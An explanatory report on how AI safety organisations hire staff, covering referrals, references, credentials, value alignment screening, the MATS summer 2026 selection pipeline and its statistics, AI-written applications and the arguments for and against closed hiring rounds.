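# Credentials, referrals and personal networks in AI safety hiring

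## How people are chosen for AI safety work

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It includes technical research, such as testing whether a model deceives its users, and governance work, such as drafting standards and advising legislators. Most organisations doing this work are small and young. They often choose staff based on recommendations from people they trust, prestigious degrees and past employers, and reputation in a community where many people know one another. Defenders say these are the best evidence available when experienced supervisors are scarce and a bad hire is damaging. Critics say that relying on them excludes able people and narrows the field.

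### Employers and the usual way in

Safety researchers work for AI companies, non-profits, government bodies and universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models, have their own safety teams. The non-profits include METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of models that people don't fully trust. The government bodies include Britain's AI Security Institute and the European Union's AI Office. At universities, safety researchers usually work in a professor's research group.

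*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the field had roughly 1,100 full-time staff, about 600 of them technical. Its tables list 50 technical staff at the British institute, 40 at Anthropic, 31 at METR, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and five at Meta, which puts about 90 of the 600 at the big AI companies. These are rough, intuitive estimates based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and one commenter put Google DeepMind's team above 40. Still, the companies do seem to have few safety staff in absolute terms. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

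A newcomer who wants to do research usually takes a course, then does a supervised project or a coding bootcamp, and then applies for a fellowship, which provides some months of training under a mentor, before getting a job. BlueDot Impact runs the best-known introductory courses. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now hold full-time AI safety roles. That is a surprisingly large number for a field that had 1,100 people in 2025, so either the field has grown fast since or BlueDot counts roles more generously. The most important fellowship for this report is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a non-profit programme based in Berkeley and London. MATS had 631 alumni by August 2026 and reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security.

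Fellowships are hard to get into. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), an overview of the published material on hiring, gives acceptance rates below 3% for many, and MATS takes 4–7% of applicants. Even so, the overview's forecast for 2026 is 2,000 to 2,500 graduating fellows, about twice the whole field's estimated headcount a year earlier. Some people do two fellowships and some go back to other work, but there are clearly many more trained juniors than before, and they are competing for posts in small organisations.

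The path is much less clear outside research. Some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree. Generalists, who run operations, events and training programmes, have few fellowships. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate of around 300 non-research fellows in 2026, compared with 2,000 in research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* concludes that personal connections look like the most promising way for generalists to find a job. It also helps to live near the field's offices and events, which are mainly in the San Francisco Bay Area, London and Washington.

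### The signals employers use

A credential is a degree, past employer or award that a hiring organization takes as a sign of ability. Examples include a doctorate in machine learning and the law degree that some government posts require.

A referral is a recommendation of a job candidate by a current employee or trusted contact, such as a researcher telling her manager that a former collaborator would suit an opening. MATS once invited looser referrals by asking readers of a call for applications to recommend people through a form.

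A reference is an assessment that an employer requests from someone who has worked with the candidate. MATS asks applicants to name two referees and contacts them only if the application gets far enough. Employers can learn much more from some references than from others. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025, and one complaint in the write-up is that "every professor says their students are brilliant". A reference is calibrated when the employer knows the referee's standards and can compare the assessment with the referee's earlier ones. For example, if a mentor has called four previous fellows "independent" and three of them turned out that way, the employer has some idea how much weight to give the word when the mentor uses it for a fifth.

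Community reputation is what people in the field have heard about a candidate, whether or not they have worked with that person. Someone who organises a well-run conference meets dozens of potential employers in a weekend, and 80,000 Hours points out that a strong reputation spreads quickly in such a closely connected field. A reputation is harder to check than a reference because no single person has to vouch for it.

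Value alignment, in hiring, means that a candidate agrees with the organisation's view of AI risk and its priorities. MATS looks for people committed to reducing catastrophic risk, not just to a career in AI. Employers can easily confuse value alignment with context, which is familiarity with the field's ideas, organisations, people and manner of argument. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, an interview study, five people on the hiring side described questions that were meant to screen for values but in practice checked which events a candidate had attended, which programmes they had joined and whether they used the right vocabulary. Employers who rely on such questions could screen out a civil servant who has worried about AI for years and let through a regular conference attendee who worries little about it.

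A good fellowship gives a fellow a known name on their CV, a mentor whom other employers trust, a circle of acquaintances and several months of context. When an employer then hires that person, it is hard to tell which of these led to the decision.

### Open and closed rounds

An open round is a hiring process that the employer advertises and anyone may enter. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* describes one in which applications for the winter 2027 cohort ran from 18 August to 6 September 2026 and were open to anyone who would be 18 by the start, with no AI safety experience required. In a closed round, the employer considers only people it already knows or is told about. Teichman found that AI companies rely heavily on internal hiring for the engineers who build safety measures into live products, because existing staff know the company's systems. Many processes fall in between. An organisation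 can advertise a post while asking its staff for names, and an open round may be decided by references at the last stage.

Open hiring rounds take a lot of reading. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that one organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. The study gives reading times from 30 seconds to about five minutes per candidate, so reading all 670 applications would take roughly six to 56 hours before any interviews.

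Accounts differ on how many applicants are suitable. One hiring manager in that study routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* relays the opposite impression of generalist posts, which attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet expectations. Both accounts are anecdotal, and the roles may differ. The disagreement matters because an employer who expects to find no suitable candidates in an open round has little reason to run one.

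### Two errors of selection

An employer can hire someone unsuitable (a false positive) or fail to hire someone able (a false negative). Employers learn much more about the first error, because the work is late or poor and a manager loses months to it. They rarely see the second, because the rejected person does good work somewhere else or never gets to do it.

An employer who sets a higher bar on a given signal accepts fewer unsuitable people but also rejects more able ones. To reduce both errors, the employer needs a better signal.

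AI safety organisations appear to favour a high bar for hiring. In interviews for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, people who had tried to enter the field described employers that openly preferred leaving a post empty to risking a wrong hire. The usual explanation is that supervision is scarce. A shortage of places can explain only some rejections of able people. A programme with 120 places and 200 good applicants must turn away 80, however well it judges, but many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*.

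### The MATS selection of summer 2026

The most detailed public record of a selection in this field is MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses of the summer 2026 MATS cohort, dated 10 May 2026. This was the first cohort for which MATS reviewed applications centrally instead of leaving each mentor's group to review its own. The analyses have no named author and sit on a generic hosting address, but they are very probably MATS's own internal work. They describe a programme with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the same numbers as on MATS's *Summer 2026* page. They also attribute one data-labelling step to "Sanyu", and the manager who runs the application process is Sanyu Rajakumar, according to MATS's *Sanyu Rajakumar* page. The method notes mention a CLAUDE.md file, which normally holds instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI may have done much of the analysis.

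At Stage 1, applicants described their background, experience and motivation and chose one or more research tracks. A language model then screened out those who clearly fell short of a minimum bar and suggested which mentors' groups each person might suit.

At Stage 2, a language model scored the remaining applications against rubrics. This was a form of structured review, which judges all candidates on the same questions or tasks with a scoring guide fixed beforehand. It was also an unusual use of AI: *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found staff at such programmes generally sceptical of letting models read CVs, except to reject obvious mismatches. In the empirical track, which covers experimental research and drew 1,683 of the applicants, the scores combined into one number from 0 to 4:

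composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution was itself a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). MATS also multiplied the research score by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on whether the applicant's experience was directly related, adjacent or distant to the research they were applying to do. An applicant who scored 3 on everything would get a composite of 3.0 with direct experience and 2.4 with distant experience. This reduction of a fifth was applied before any mentor had looked at the application.

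At Stage 3, the remaining applicants applied to particular streams, each made up of one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors could read the references, set work tests, hold interviews and rank the applicants they wanted. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the counts.

| Point reached | Applicants | Share of all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
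| Passed the language-model screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached Stage 3 | 804 | 36.5% |
| A stream engaged with them (work test, interview or ranking) | 519 | 23.6% |
| At least one stream ranked them | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 ranked applicants went on a waiting list. Stage 2 scoring removed the most people (1,187), compared with 212 at the initial screen.

Most of the MATS results measure success by whether an applicant was "ranked", meaning that at least one stream put the applicant on its list. In *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, MATS prefers this measure to offers because the size of the cohort limits offers but not rankings. A ranking shows that a mentor wanted to work with the applicant, but not that the applicant later did well. No mentor evaluations of this cohort existed when MATS did the analysis.

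The size of the Stage 3 group also varies from page to page. It is about 600 in the written description and 804 in the table above. MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* uses 791, the empirical-track applicants whose records list at least one stream they applied to at Stage 3. Results on how well a signal predicts mentors' choices at that stage are based on these 791 applicants.

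MATS also tried to measure value alignment numerically. Applicants ranked a set of AI risks and received a score from 0 to 100 for how closely their order matched a reference order, according to *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* Unlike an interviewer's hunch about values, this method is explicit, but an applicant who had thought hard about the risks and reached a different order would score lower.

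### How to tell whether a signal works

AUC ("area under the curve"), a statistic that comes up repeatedly in this debate, is the chance that a signal scores a randomly drawn chosen applicant above a randomly drawn unchosen one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means the signal separates the two groups perfectly. Suppose mentors choose two applicants with composite scores of 3.1 and 2.4 and pass over three with 2.8, 2.0 and 1.5. There are six pairs of one chosen and one unchosen applicant, and the chosen one has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

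Predictive validity is how closely a selection signal tracks later performance, usually given as a correlation. A correlation of 0 means the signal has no linear relationship with performance, and 1 means the linear relationship is perfect. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that the signal accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters unexplained.

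The AUCs in the MATS analysis mostly measure how well a signal matches the selectors' decisions, rather than how well it predicts good work. If mentors share a bias towards a certain kind of applicant, a signal with the same bias will get a high AUC. MATS found that in earlier cohorts, a coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them.

A test's predictive validity is hard to measure because an employer sees the later work only of the people it hired. If a test screens out everyone below a high mark, those who remain have similar marks. The correlation between marks and performance will usually be weaker among them than it would have been across all applicants, even if the test did a good job of keeping unsuitable people out.

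## The case for hiring through trusted contacts

The main argument for hiring through trusted contacts is that supervisors are scarce. In Teichman's interviews for MATS, employers described many talented juniors and too few senior researchers to train them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision and can do useful work straight away.

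It is hard to tell from an application whether someone is like that. These employers most valued having worked with the candidate themselves or, failing that, a calibrated reference from someone who had. MATS reports that employers learned much more from this than from credentials, interviews or even publications. A paper shows that a project succeeded, but a close collaborator also knows who chose the question and how often a supervisor had to step in.

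### Why supervisors are scarce

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* (*Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, January 2026) that some managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people reporting to them. He believed one manager on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. That team was tripling in size each year, and the non-profit FAR.AI was doubling. If nobody leaves, a team that doubles every year has half its staff in their first year, and a team that triples has two thirds. Under those conditions, Kidd said, the main question about a candidate is whether they are good enough to justify the "extra management overhead". Hiring managers told him they had the money and the need but couldn't find people who met their bar.

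Other evidence supports this. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that employers wanted people who could own and lead work independently. Most had fewer than 50 staff and couldn't match big technology companies' pay. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 advertised posts at eight safety organisations in June 2026. Only 6% (about four) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. A shortage of supervisors would explain this, though employers may also be hiring juniors from fellowships without advertising.

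AI may be making the shortage worse. Teichman's interviewees said experienced engineers notice when AI-generated code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it and build on it until someone has to rewrite it. They expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years, and demand for research taste to rise. Research taste is the ability to pick promising questions and scope a project without constant guidance, and it is particularly hard to see on a CV.

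MATS describes its write-up as a synthesis of impressions, and it interviewed few people in governance. It also has a stake in the conclusion, since its fellows leave with the kind of reference it says employers want. Supervision isn't the only limit on hiring, since some larger organisations clearly had the capacity to take on more people but couldn't get the headcount approved. Still, the basic claim seems right to the extent that Kidd, BlueDot and the job adverts can confirm it. It explains why employers want unusually good evidence about candidates, but not whether trusted contacts supply it.

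### What a trusted referee knows

*Some surprising hiring practices I follow* gives the fullest account of how to calibrate a reference. It is by a hiring manager with more than ten years' experience in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that supplied many of AI safety's early staff and funders. The manager looks for referees who have worked with both the manager and the applicant, and so knows roughly how good each referee is at the skill in question and how effusive they usually are.

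In a small field, referees also have a reason to be honest. Someone who oversells a friend will probably have to deal with the same employer again, and may want that employer to trust their next recommendation. Large companies and local governments often confirm only a person's job title and dates of employment, partly to avoid disputes. They can hire with so little information because a mediocre employee does less harm in a big organisation than in a start-up, where one mediocre early hire can cause the company to fail.

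The people who know a candidate best often have a conflict of interest. A close colleague probably likes the candidate, and a member of the same lab may gain from the candidate's success. *Some surprising hiring practices I follow* recommends discounting such references according to how serious the conflict is, rather than ignoring them. This makes sense when the employer can judge how serious the conflict is, which again requires knowing the referee.

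A commenter on the same post, who also hires, reported that nearly all their most successful hires had come from following a well-designed process. The only successful exceptions were people the commenter had already worked with extensively. This is one person's experience, but it supports the narrow version of the defenders' claim, about hiring direct collaborators. It doesn't support hiring someone because a friend met them at a conference. The commenter also turns down most requests for informal references, because candidates often don't know that an employer is asking about them, and some haven't told their current manager that they are looking for a job.

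Some of Teichman's interviewees said that a three-month fellowship project is often too short to show whether someone can do research independently or works well only under close supervision. They wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation at the end, covering qualities such as research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would make references easier to compare and let employers learn from mentors whom nobody on their staff knows.

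Some employers put less weight on contacts. *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, written at Apollo Research in 2023, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, says that a social network "helps a bit" but can't make up for weak skills. Its author thought most safety organisations' interviews were meritocratic and informative about the candidate.

### What an open round costs

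Thorough hiring takes a lot of staff time per candidate. METR uses some combination of a coding screen, take-home tests, technical and behavioural interviews, and an in-person work trial. Small organisations often use a similar process, according to *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* (gergo, 2025), a post by a writer on building the AI safety field. They are reluctant to hire anyone they might later have to dismiss, partly because funders can take a dismissal as a sign of bad management. A closed round with a few referred candidates takes much less work, and managers in a small community believe they already know most of the people who could do a specialised job.

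Mieux Donner, a French charity that promotes effective giving, ran an open hiring round in 2026, when it had the equivalent of about two full-time staff. The round took 160 hours, or two weeks of the whole organisation's work if staff did all of it. The two strongest candidates came from outreach and referrals, a category that included a newsletter and direct messages on LinkedIn as well as personal contacts. Mieux Donner doesn't work on AI safety, but many AI safety groups are also very small.

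The number of applications varies widely. The safety employer mentioned earlier received 670 for a single post. Ball (2025) applied for about 25 jobs linked to effective altruism and reported in *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* that each attracted hundreds of candidates, and one more than 1,200. One person replied that at least 800 of the 1,200 were probably automated or very low-effort. Another, who had run five rounds at 80,000 Hours, reported between 91 and 137 applicants for each. An employer with about 100 applications can read them all properly, so volume is a good argument for closed rounds only at some organisations.

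After all those applications, Ball concluded that employers should try their professional networks and candidates who narrowly missed out in earlier rounds before opening a new round. She thought that many people could do a typical communications or fundraising job well enough, and that the gain from finding the very best was too small to justify a long search.

Several hiring managers disagreed. One commenter cited a survey in which leaders in the movement put the difference in value between their first and second choices at a median of $50,000 for a junior post and $225,000 for a senior one. Ball pointed out that the survey had only seven respondents. Another commenter doubted that employers could identify the best candidate so reliably, since the same organisation might well choose someone else if it ran its process again with different test questions.

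Lauren, a commenter who works on careers in animal advocacy, argued that a wrong hire costs three to five times as much as a hiring round and that hiring through networks makes one more likely. Ball replied that the savings from skipping the round would still outweigh the losses unless disastrous hires were common. If a wrong hire costs as much as five rounds, skipping the round saves money as long as it leads to fewer than one additional wrong hire in every five appointments. Neither had data on how often skipping the round leads to a wrong hire. The high cost of a bad hire, which defenders of closed rounds often mention, therefore supports their case only if referrals make bad hires rarer.

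Another reason to search through contacts is that an advert mostly reaches people who are looking for a job, and someone happy in their current post may never see it. To find such people, an employer can go through its staff's networks name by name, ask fellowships for shortlists, and ask everyone it approaches to suggest others. Precise questions help. "Who is the best researcher you know?" is likely to bring up famous names, but people have to remember actual work to say which of their former colleagues was best at turning a vague question into a research plan.

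An organisation with a small network can recruit through a larger one. The headhunting team at 80,000 Hours uses an AI system to search a database of more than 16,000 candidates, and a human headhunter then refines the list. According to De Santis, the team ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter and has helped to place more than 40 people since 2025. Employers avoid reading hundreds of applications and can still find people they don't know, but only if those people are in the database.

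### AI-written applications

AI has made written applications easier to produce and less informative. LinkedIn's chief executive said in September 2026 that job seekers were sending 30% more applications than before the pandemic and that it had become harder to know who could do the job (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*). In AI safety, hiring teams have complained of CVs that match the job description too precisely to be genuine. One recruiter spoke to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their CVs.

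The best evidence on how this affects hiring comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short tasks. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used a language model to measure how closely each application for a coding job addressed the employer's post. Before AI writing tools became common, an increase of one standard deviation in this tailoring raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering their bid by $26, when bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and workers who made that effort were more likely to finish the job successfully. After the tools spread, tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job.

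Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which employers could learn nothing from written applications. Compared with the market before AI, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied how employers on the same site responded after April 2023, when the site gave some workers a tool that wrote a cover letter with one click. The correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%, while the correlation between replies and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past work on the site, rose by 22%. Defenders of referrals recommend a similar shift, towards relying on what people say about a candidate's earlier work when anyone can produce a good letter.

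However, the signal employers turned to may not have been a good one. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the characteristics employers could see on the site, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in workers' ability. A signal can therefore be hard to fake and still be a poor guide to ability. The estimate doesn't show that references are uninformative, because a stranger's star rating is much cruder than a detailed account from a trusted colleague. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion after the tool arrived, and noted that relying on reputation may favour established workers over newcomers.

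Safety employers don't rely on cover letters alone, and a work test can replace some of the lost information. But AI affects tests too. Kidd said that MATS's coding tests detect AI use, and that tests that allow it are harder to design and mark. Someone who watched a candidate work for six months has information that a chatbot can't supply, and this part of the defenders' argument has probably become stronger since 2023.

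### Context and value alignment

Some employers turn down skilled people for lacking context. In the post on experienced professionals, gergo describes someone who applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety now called Coefficient Giving. The funder rejected the application in the first round, and the applicant couldn't see why. Soon after, having attended an effective altruism conference, the applicant said, "Oh, I get it now."

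The post uses "context" very broadly. It includes knowing what the main organisations do and how they expect their work to reduce risk, and knowing ideas such as existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future) and AI takeoff (how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it). It also includes knowing the field's history and well-known books, and having volunteered or met people at events. Much of this is plainly useful to someone who has to choose between projects, because a strategist who doesn't know why an earlier plan failed may propose it again.

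Managers also have a practical reason to look for value alignment. They want to know whether a candidate takes catastrophic risk seriously and how the candidate would weigh it against AI's present harms. A manager and an employee who disagree about this may have the same argument every time the team sets its priorities, which takes up supervision time the organisation can't spare. gergo doesn't think staff need to agree on every detail, and advises candidates not to fake their views. Critics object that screening for agreement can also screen out useful dissent.

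The importance of context depends on the job. These are gergo's own judgements:

| Context matters less | Context matters more |
| --- | --- |
| Experimental technical research, such as studying a model's internal workings | Theoretical technical research |
| Specialisms such as information security and the governance of computing hardware | Broad policy and strategy research |
| Marketing and communications | Building the field, and raising money from its own funders |
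| Operations | Middle and senior management |

He also expects it to matter less for juniors, whom an organisation can teach. For senior posts that need a lot of context, he expects employers to prefer a less experienced insider to a seasoned professional who might disagree about which risks matter most. Because supervisors are scarce, employers want experienced people, who need less supervision, but they distrust those from outside the field. That leaves very few suitable candidates, all of them experienced insiders, and in a field this small the employer has probably heard of most of them.

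David Kristoffersson, a hiring manager at a small safety group, replied that he needs people to understand certain ideas but doesn't care whether they know the community's words for them. For example, a candidate should have thought about how fast AI might develop, but needn't know the phrase "takeoff speed". This seems like the right distinction, and it makes contacts less necessary for judging whether a candidate has enough context, because an interviewer can find out in half an hour whether someone understands an idea.

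The case for hiring through trusted contacts also depends on how long it takes to acquire context. BlueDot calls lack of context the biggest barrier for capable people entering the field and offers a free 30-hour course to supply it. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) surveyed 38 leaders of AI safety organisations, several of whom thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could be enough for talented people going into jobs outside technical research. Tom Rowlands, who worked at Open Philanthropy but was speaking for himself, thought some senior jobs require much more. A grantmaker may have to know the strengths and weaknesses of competing approaches and who else is funding them. If 30 hours of study is enough for a job, an employer has little reason to reject a skilled outsider for lacking context. The case is much stronger for grantmakers and research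 directors, whose judgement a colleague may have seen over several years.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an employer receives 500 applications, and 25 of the applicants (5%) can do the job well. The employer sets a test that 70% of those 25 pass, along with 10% of the other 475. On average, 17.5 able applicants and 47.5 unsuitable ones pass, so someone who passes has a 27% chance (17.5 out of 65) of being able. Most of those who pass are unsuitable, even though the test is fairly good, because so many more unsuitable people took it.

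Now suppose that a trusted referee endorses half of the able candidates they have worked with and a tenth of the others. An endorsement is then five times likelier for an able candidate. To update the chance, the employer multiplies the odds by five:

odds before the endorsement = 17.5 / 47.5 ≈ 0.37

odds after the endorsement = 0.37 × 5 ≈ 1.84

chance that the candidate is able = 1.84 / (1 + 1.84) ≈ 65%

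An employer who picked at random from the people who passed would choose wrongly almost three times in four, but about one time in three with the endorsement. That is a large improvement for an organisation with one overworked supervisor, and getting the endorsement may take only a phone call.

An employer who requires an endorsement excludes able candidates who lack one. If one able candidate in ten has such a referee, only two or three of the 25 able applicants will be eligible, and on average fewer than two of those will also pass the test. One in ten is plausible, since 250 of the 2,203 applicants (about 11%) in MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* named a referee from an AI safety organisation. An employer can avoid much of this loss by using endorsements where they exist and treating a missing one as no evidence either way. If there is only one post to fill, though,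 the endorsed candidate will still usually get it.

The benefit depends heavily on the assumptions, as the following variations show.

| What the employer knows | Chance that the candidate is able |
| --- | --- |
| Passed the test | 27% |
| Passed, and has an endorsement five times likelier for an able candidate | 65% |
| Passed, and has an endorsement only twice as likely for an able candidate | 42% |
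| Passed, and has an endorsement from a referee who praises everyone | 27% |
| Passed two independent tests of the same quality | 72% |
| Passed one test, when 20% of applicants are able instead of 5% | 64% |

The most important assumption is that the referee is about five times as likely to praise an able candidate as a less able one. The employer has to know this ratio, but few have seen enough of a referee's earlier judgements to estimate it with any precision. The endorsement also has to add information that the test didn't provide. If a referee recommends a candidate for the same quick coding that the test measured, multiplying the odds by five counts that strength twice. The endorsement adds much more if it concerns something the test missed, such as whether the candidate can run a project alone.

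A second test would do slightly better than the endorsement, and all 65 people who passed the first test could take it. On average, it would leave about 12 of the 25 able applicants in the running. But the employer would have to design it, run it 65 times and make sure that it didn't repeat the first test's mistakes. Small organisations say they lack the resources for this kind of work.

The defenders' case also assumes that able applicants are rare. An applicant who passes the test in a pool where 20% are able is about as likely to be able as one who both passes and is endorsed in a pool where 5% are. The hiring manager who regularly saw at least 20 promising people in a round therefore needs referees less than an employer who finds almost nobody suitable among hundreds.

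## The case that networks and credentials shut out able people

Critics of hiring through contacts think that there are more able applicants than employers believe, and that employers who rely on contacts have no good way of finding this out.

Critics of hiring through networks and credentials make two claims. The first is that it is unfair, because of two equally able people, the one with better contacts or a more famous university is more likely to get the job. Researchers could test this by comparing applicants of similar ability and different connections. The second is that the field's work suffers, because organisations hire weaker staff or staff who share the same blind spots. Testing this requires evidence about the quality of the work.

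Either claim can be true without the other. A programme that picks the people its staff know from a pool of equally good applicants treats the others unfairly, but its cohort is no weaker. A fair exam on the ideas of one online forum could still select people who all make the same mistakes.

### Employers don't see whom they missed

*The Ethics of False Negatives in Interviewing* (2019) points out that employers rarely find out when they have rejected someone good, so an employer who does this often won't notice the high error rate. The employer will think that the applicants are poor and that interviewing is expensive. This could partly explain why the hiring manager saw at least 20 promising people in every round while the employers saw almost none among hundreds. Employers who screen for the wrong things would see few promising people even if their applicants were equally good.

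Employers therefore tend to become more cautious. After a bad hire, a manager may add an interview or ask for another reference, but rejecting a good candidate doesn't prompt the manager to drop a requirement.

A simple calculation shows how much caution makes sense. Suppose a good hire is worth G to the organisation, compared with leaving the post empty, and a bad hire costs it L. If a candidate has a chance p of being good, hiring them pays on average when

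p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (L + G)

If the gain from a good hire equals the loss from a bad one, the employer should want a better than even chance that the candidate will work out. If the gain is three times the loss, a 25% chance is enough. But three in four people hired at that threshold would turn out badly, and few managers would keep hiring this way after the first two or three bad hires.

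A recruiter at the Centre for Effective Altruism noted in *Hiring*, a 2023 post, that many organisations believe the best candidate may be far more valuable than a typical one. If they are right, and few people could do the job, they should worry more about overlooking a capable candidate. The recruiter also suspected that some organisations were filtering on traits that merely correlate with competence.

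The best reply is that G and L vary a lot between jobs. A competent bookkeeper provides nearly as much value as an excellent one, while a careless one can do serious damage, so caution is sensible when hiring bookkeepers. An employer who can end an appointment after two or three months can take more risks than one whose unsuitable staff stay for years. Where supervisors are scarce, L also includes the months of supervision that someone else could have used.

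*The Ethics of False Negatives in Interviewing* accepts that an employer can do well while rejecting many good people, as long as enough of them apply. The employer then loses mainly what it spends on extra interviews, and the objection to rejecting good people is mostly about fairness. If able applicants are rare, as defenders of referrals say, missing one harms the organisation much more. Scarcity is therefore a reason both to look for better evidence and to worry about rejecting people who lack a referee.

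An employer can partly check whether it rejected able people. On *Some surprising hiring practices I follow*, the commenter who credited a well-designed process for most of their good hires said they never learned how good the rejected people were. Someone replied that candidates often apply to several similar organisations, so an employer can see what they go on to do. This only works for people who get in somewhere else, not for those who gave up or those whom every employer rejected for the same bad reason.

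Another commenter suggested letting a few randomly chosen rejects through to the next stage. Suppose an employer rejects 400 people on their written applications, gives 20 of them the work test anyway, and two do well. The best estimate is that 10% of the rejects, about 40 people, would have done well, but with such a small sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. A small organisation would have to repeat this over several rounds, or pool its results with others', to learn much. Still, 20 extra tests is a modest amount of work for information that employers otherwise never get.

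### What community signals measure

*Organizations prioritising neat signals of EA alignment might systematically miss good candidates* is a first-hand account by a structural engineer and project manager with 18 years' experience, who had held senior roles at small companies and worked with teams on five continents. The engineer applied for six junior operations jobs at organisations linked to effective altruism (EA). Five didn't respond, and the sixth rejected the application before an interview.

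People working at such organisations suggested that the CV lacked the usual signs of involvement. The engineer had followed the movement for four years and donated to its funds, but had never posted on its forum, joined its online groups, applied for careers coaching from 80,000 Hours or taken a public pledge to donate. The engineer also shared no LinkedIn contacts with people in the movement, and had started some volunteering too late to include it on the CV.

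Most of these signals take unpaid time, and a pledge costs money. The engineer could get them because the two partners took turns earning and volunteering. A single parent with a full-time job might be just as committed but have far fewer of these signals.

An employer filling several operations posts replied that the account bothered them "a great deal" and that the engineer sounded like a great fit. They tried to screen for alignment only as far as each job required, and some of their jobs required none. They had also learned to ask applicants directly how familiar they were with effective altruism, because even very involved people often have CVs that don't mention it. Asking is sensible because applicants can answer in minutes instead of spending months building up a forum record. But the engineer had already answered such questions, mentioning the four years of interest and a change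 of career, without success.

One reader objected that six applications is a small sample. If a well-qualified applicant has a 10% chance of an interview each time, the chance of getting none from six applications is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Even with a 30% chance each time, it is about 12%. The engineer reported a much better response after acquiring many of the missing signals, and concluded that most of these employers required them. This is suggestive, but employers may have been responding to the relevant experience and potential referees that volunteering also provides.

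Signals that take effort are evidence of commitment. Someone who spends their evenings on a subject for a year is probably more committed than someone who only writes that they care about it, particularly now that AI can do the writing. But the sacrifice involved depends on a person's circumstances as well as their commitment. Ten hours a week may be all of a parent's spare time and a small part of a student's, so the same record implies more commitment in the parent, which an employer who only counts posts and events will miss.

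Peter Drotos, who works in hardware and commented on gergo's post about experienced professionals, had spent 5 to 15 hours a week for two years on changing careers, or roughly 500 to 1,500 hours in total. He was still waiting for an offer that met the bar he had set himself. He had felt his lack of context most when trying to gain it, because careers advisers and conferences also expected him to have it. He thought that was reasonable but wanted them to state their expectations openly. The structural engineer asked the same of employers, which would take one sentence in the advert.

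### Elite universities and like-minded staff

A degree from a famous university is a different sort of signal, because people outside the community awarded it. Critics within effective altruism object that an organisation recruiting from the same 10 or 20 universities will get staff with similar backgrounds, who are prone to groupthink. Some add that such staff have seldom needed help themselves and may misjudge which problems matter.

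Universities also select partly on family circumstances. In the 2010s, Harvard admitted about a third of applicants who were children of alumni, more than five times its overall rate. Some of that gap may reflect stronger applications, but a Harvard degree isn't a pure measure of ability. Oxford strongly advises students not to rely on earnings from a job to fund their studies, which is easier for those with savings or parental support.

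Most people who defend elite degrees as a signal accept that the signal is imperfect, but they disagree about when to use it. Some would give these degrees weight when hiring founders, senior managers and specialists, because competence matters most in those jobs, and ignore them for entry-level posts so that people from other universities can get experience. Others would do the reverse. They argue that applicants for a summer internship have little track record, and a selective university has at least done some filtering, whereas an employer can check a mid-career applicant's past projects and references.

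The second position fits better with what an employer can learn from a degree. But it would make the first job harder to get for people from less famous universities, who could then struggle to build the track record that is supposed to replace the degree. Under the alternative, if an organisation hires such people as juniors but never promotes them, they would do better to build a reputation elsewhere first, and the field would lose them for years.

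A work test makes the degree less important at any level. Once an employer has seen an applicant do the main task of the job, the degree is useful only if it predicts something the test missed. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has tested thousands of applicants, says it has noticed no link between elite degrees and success there.

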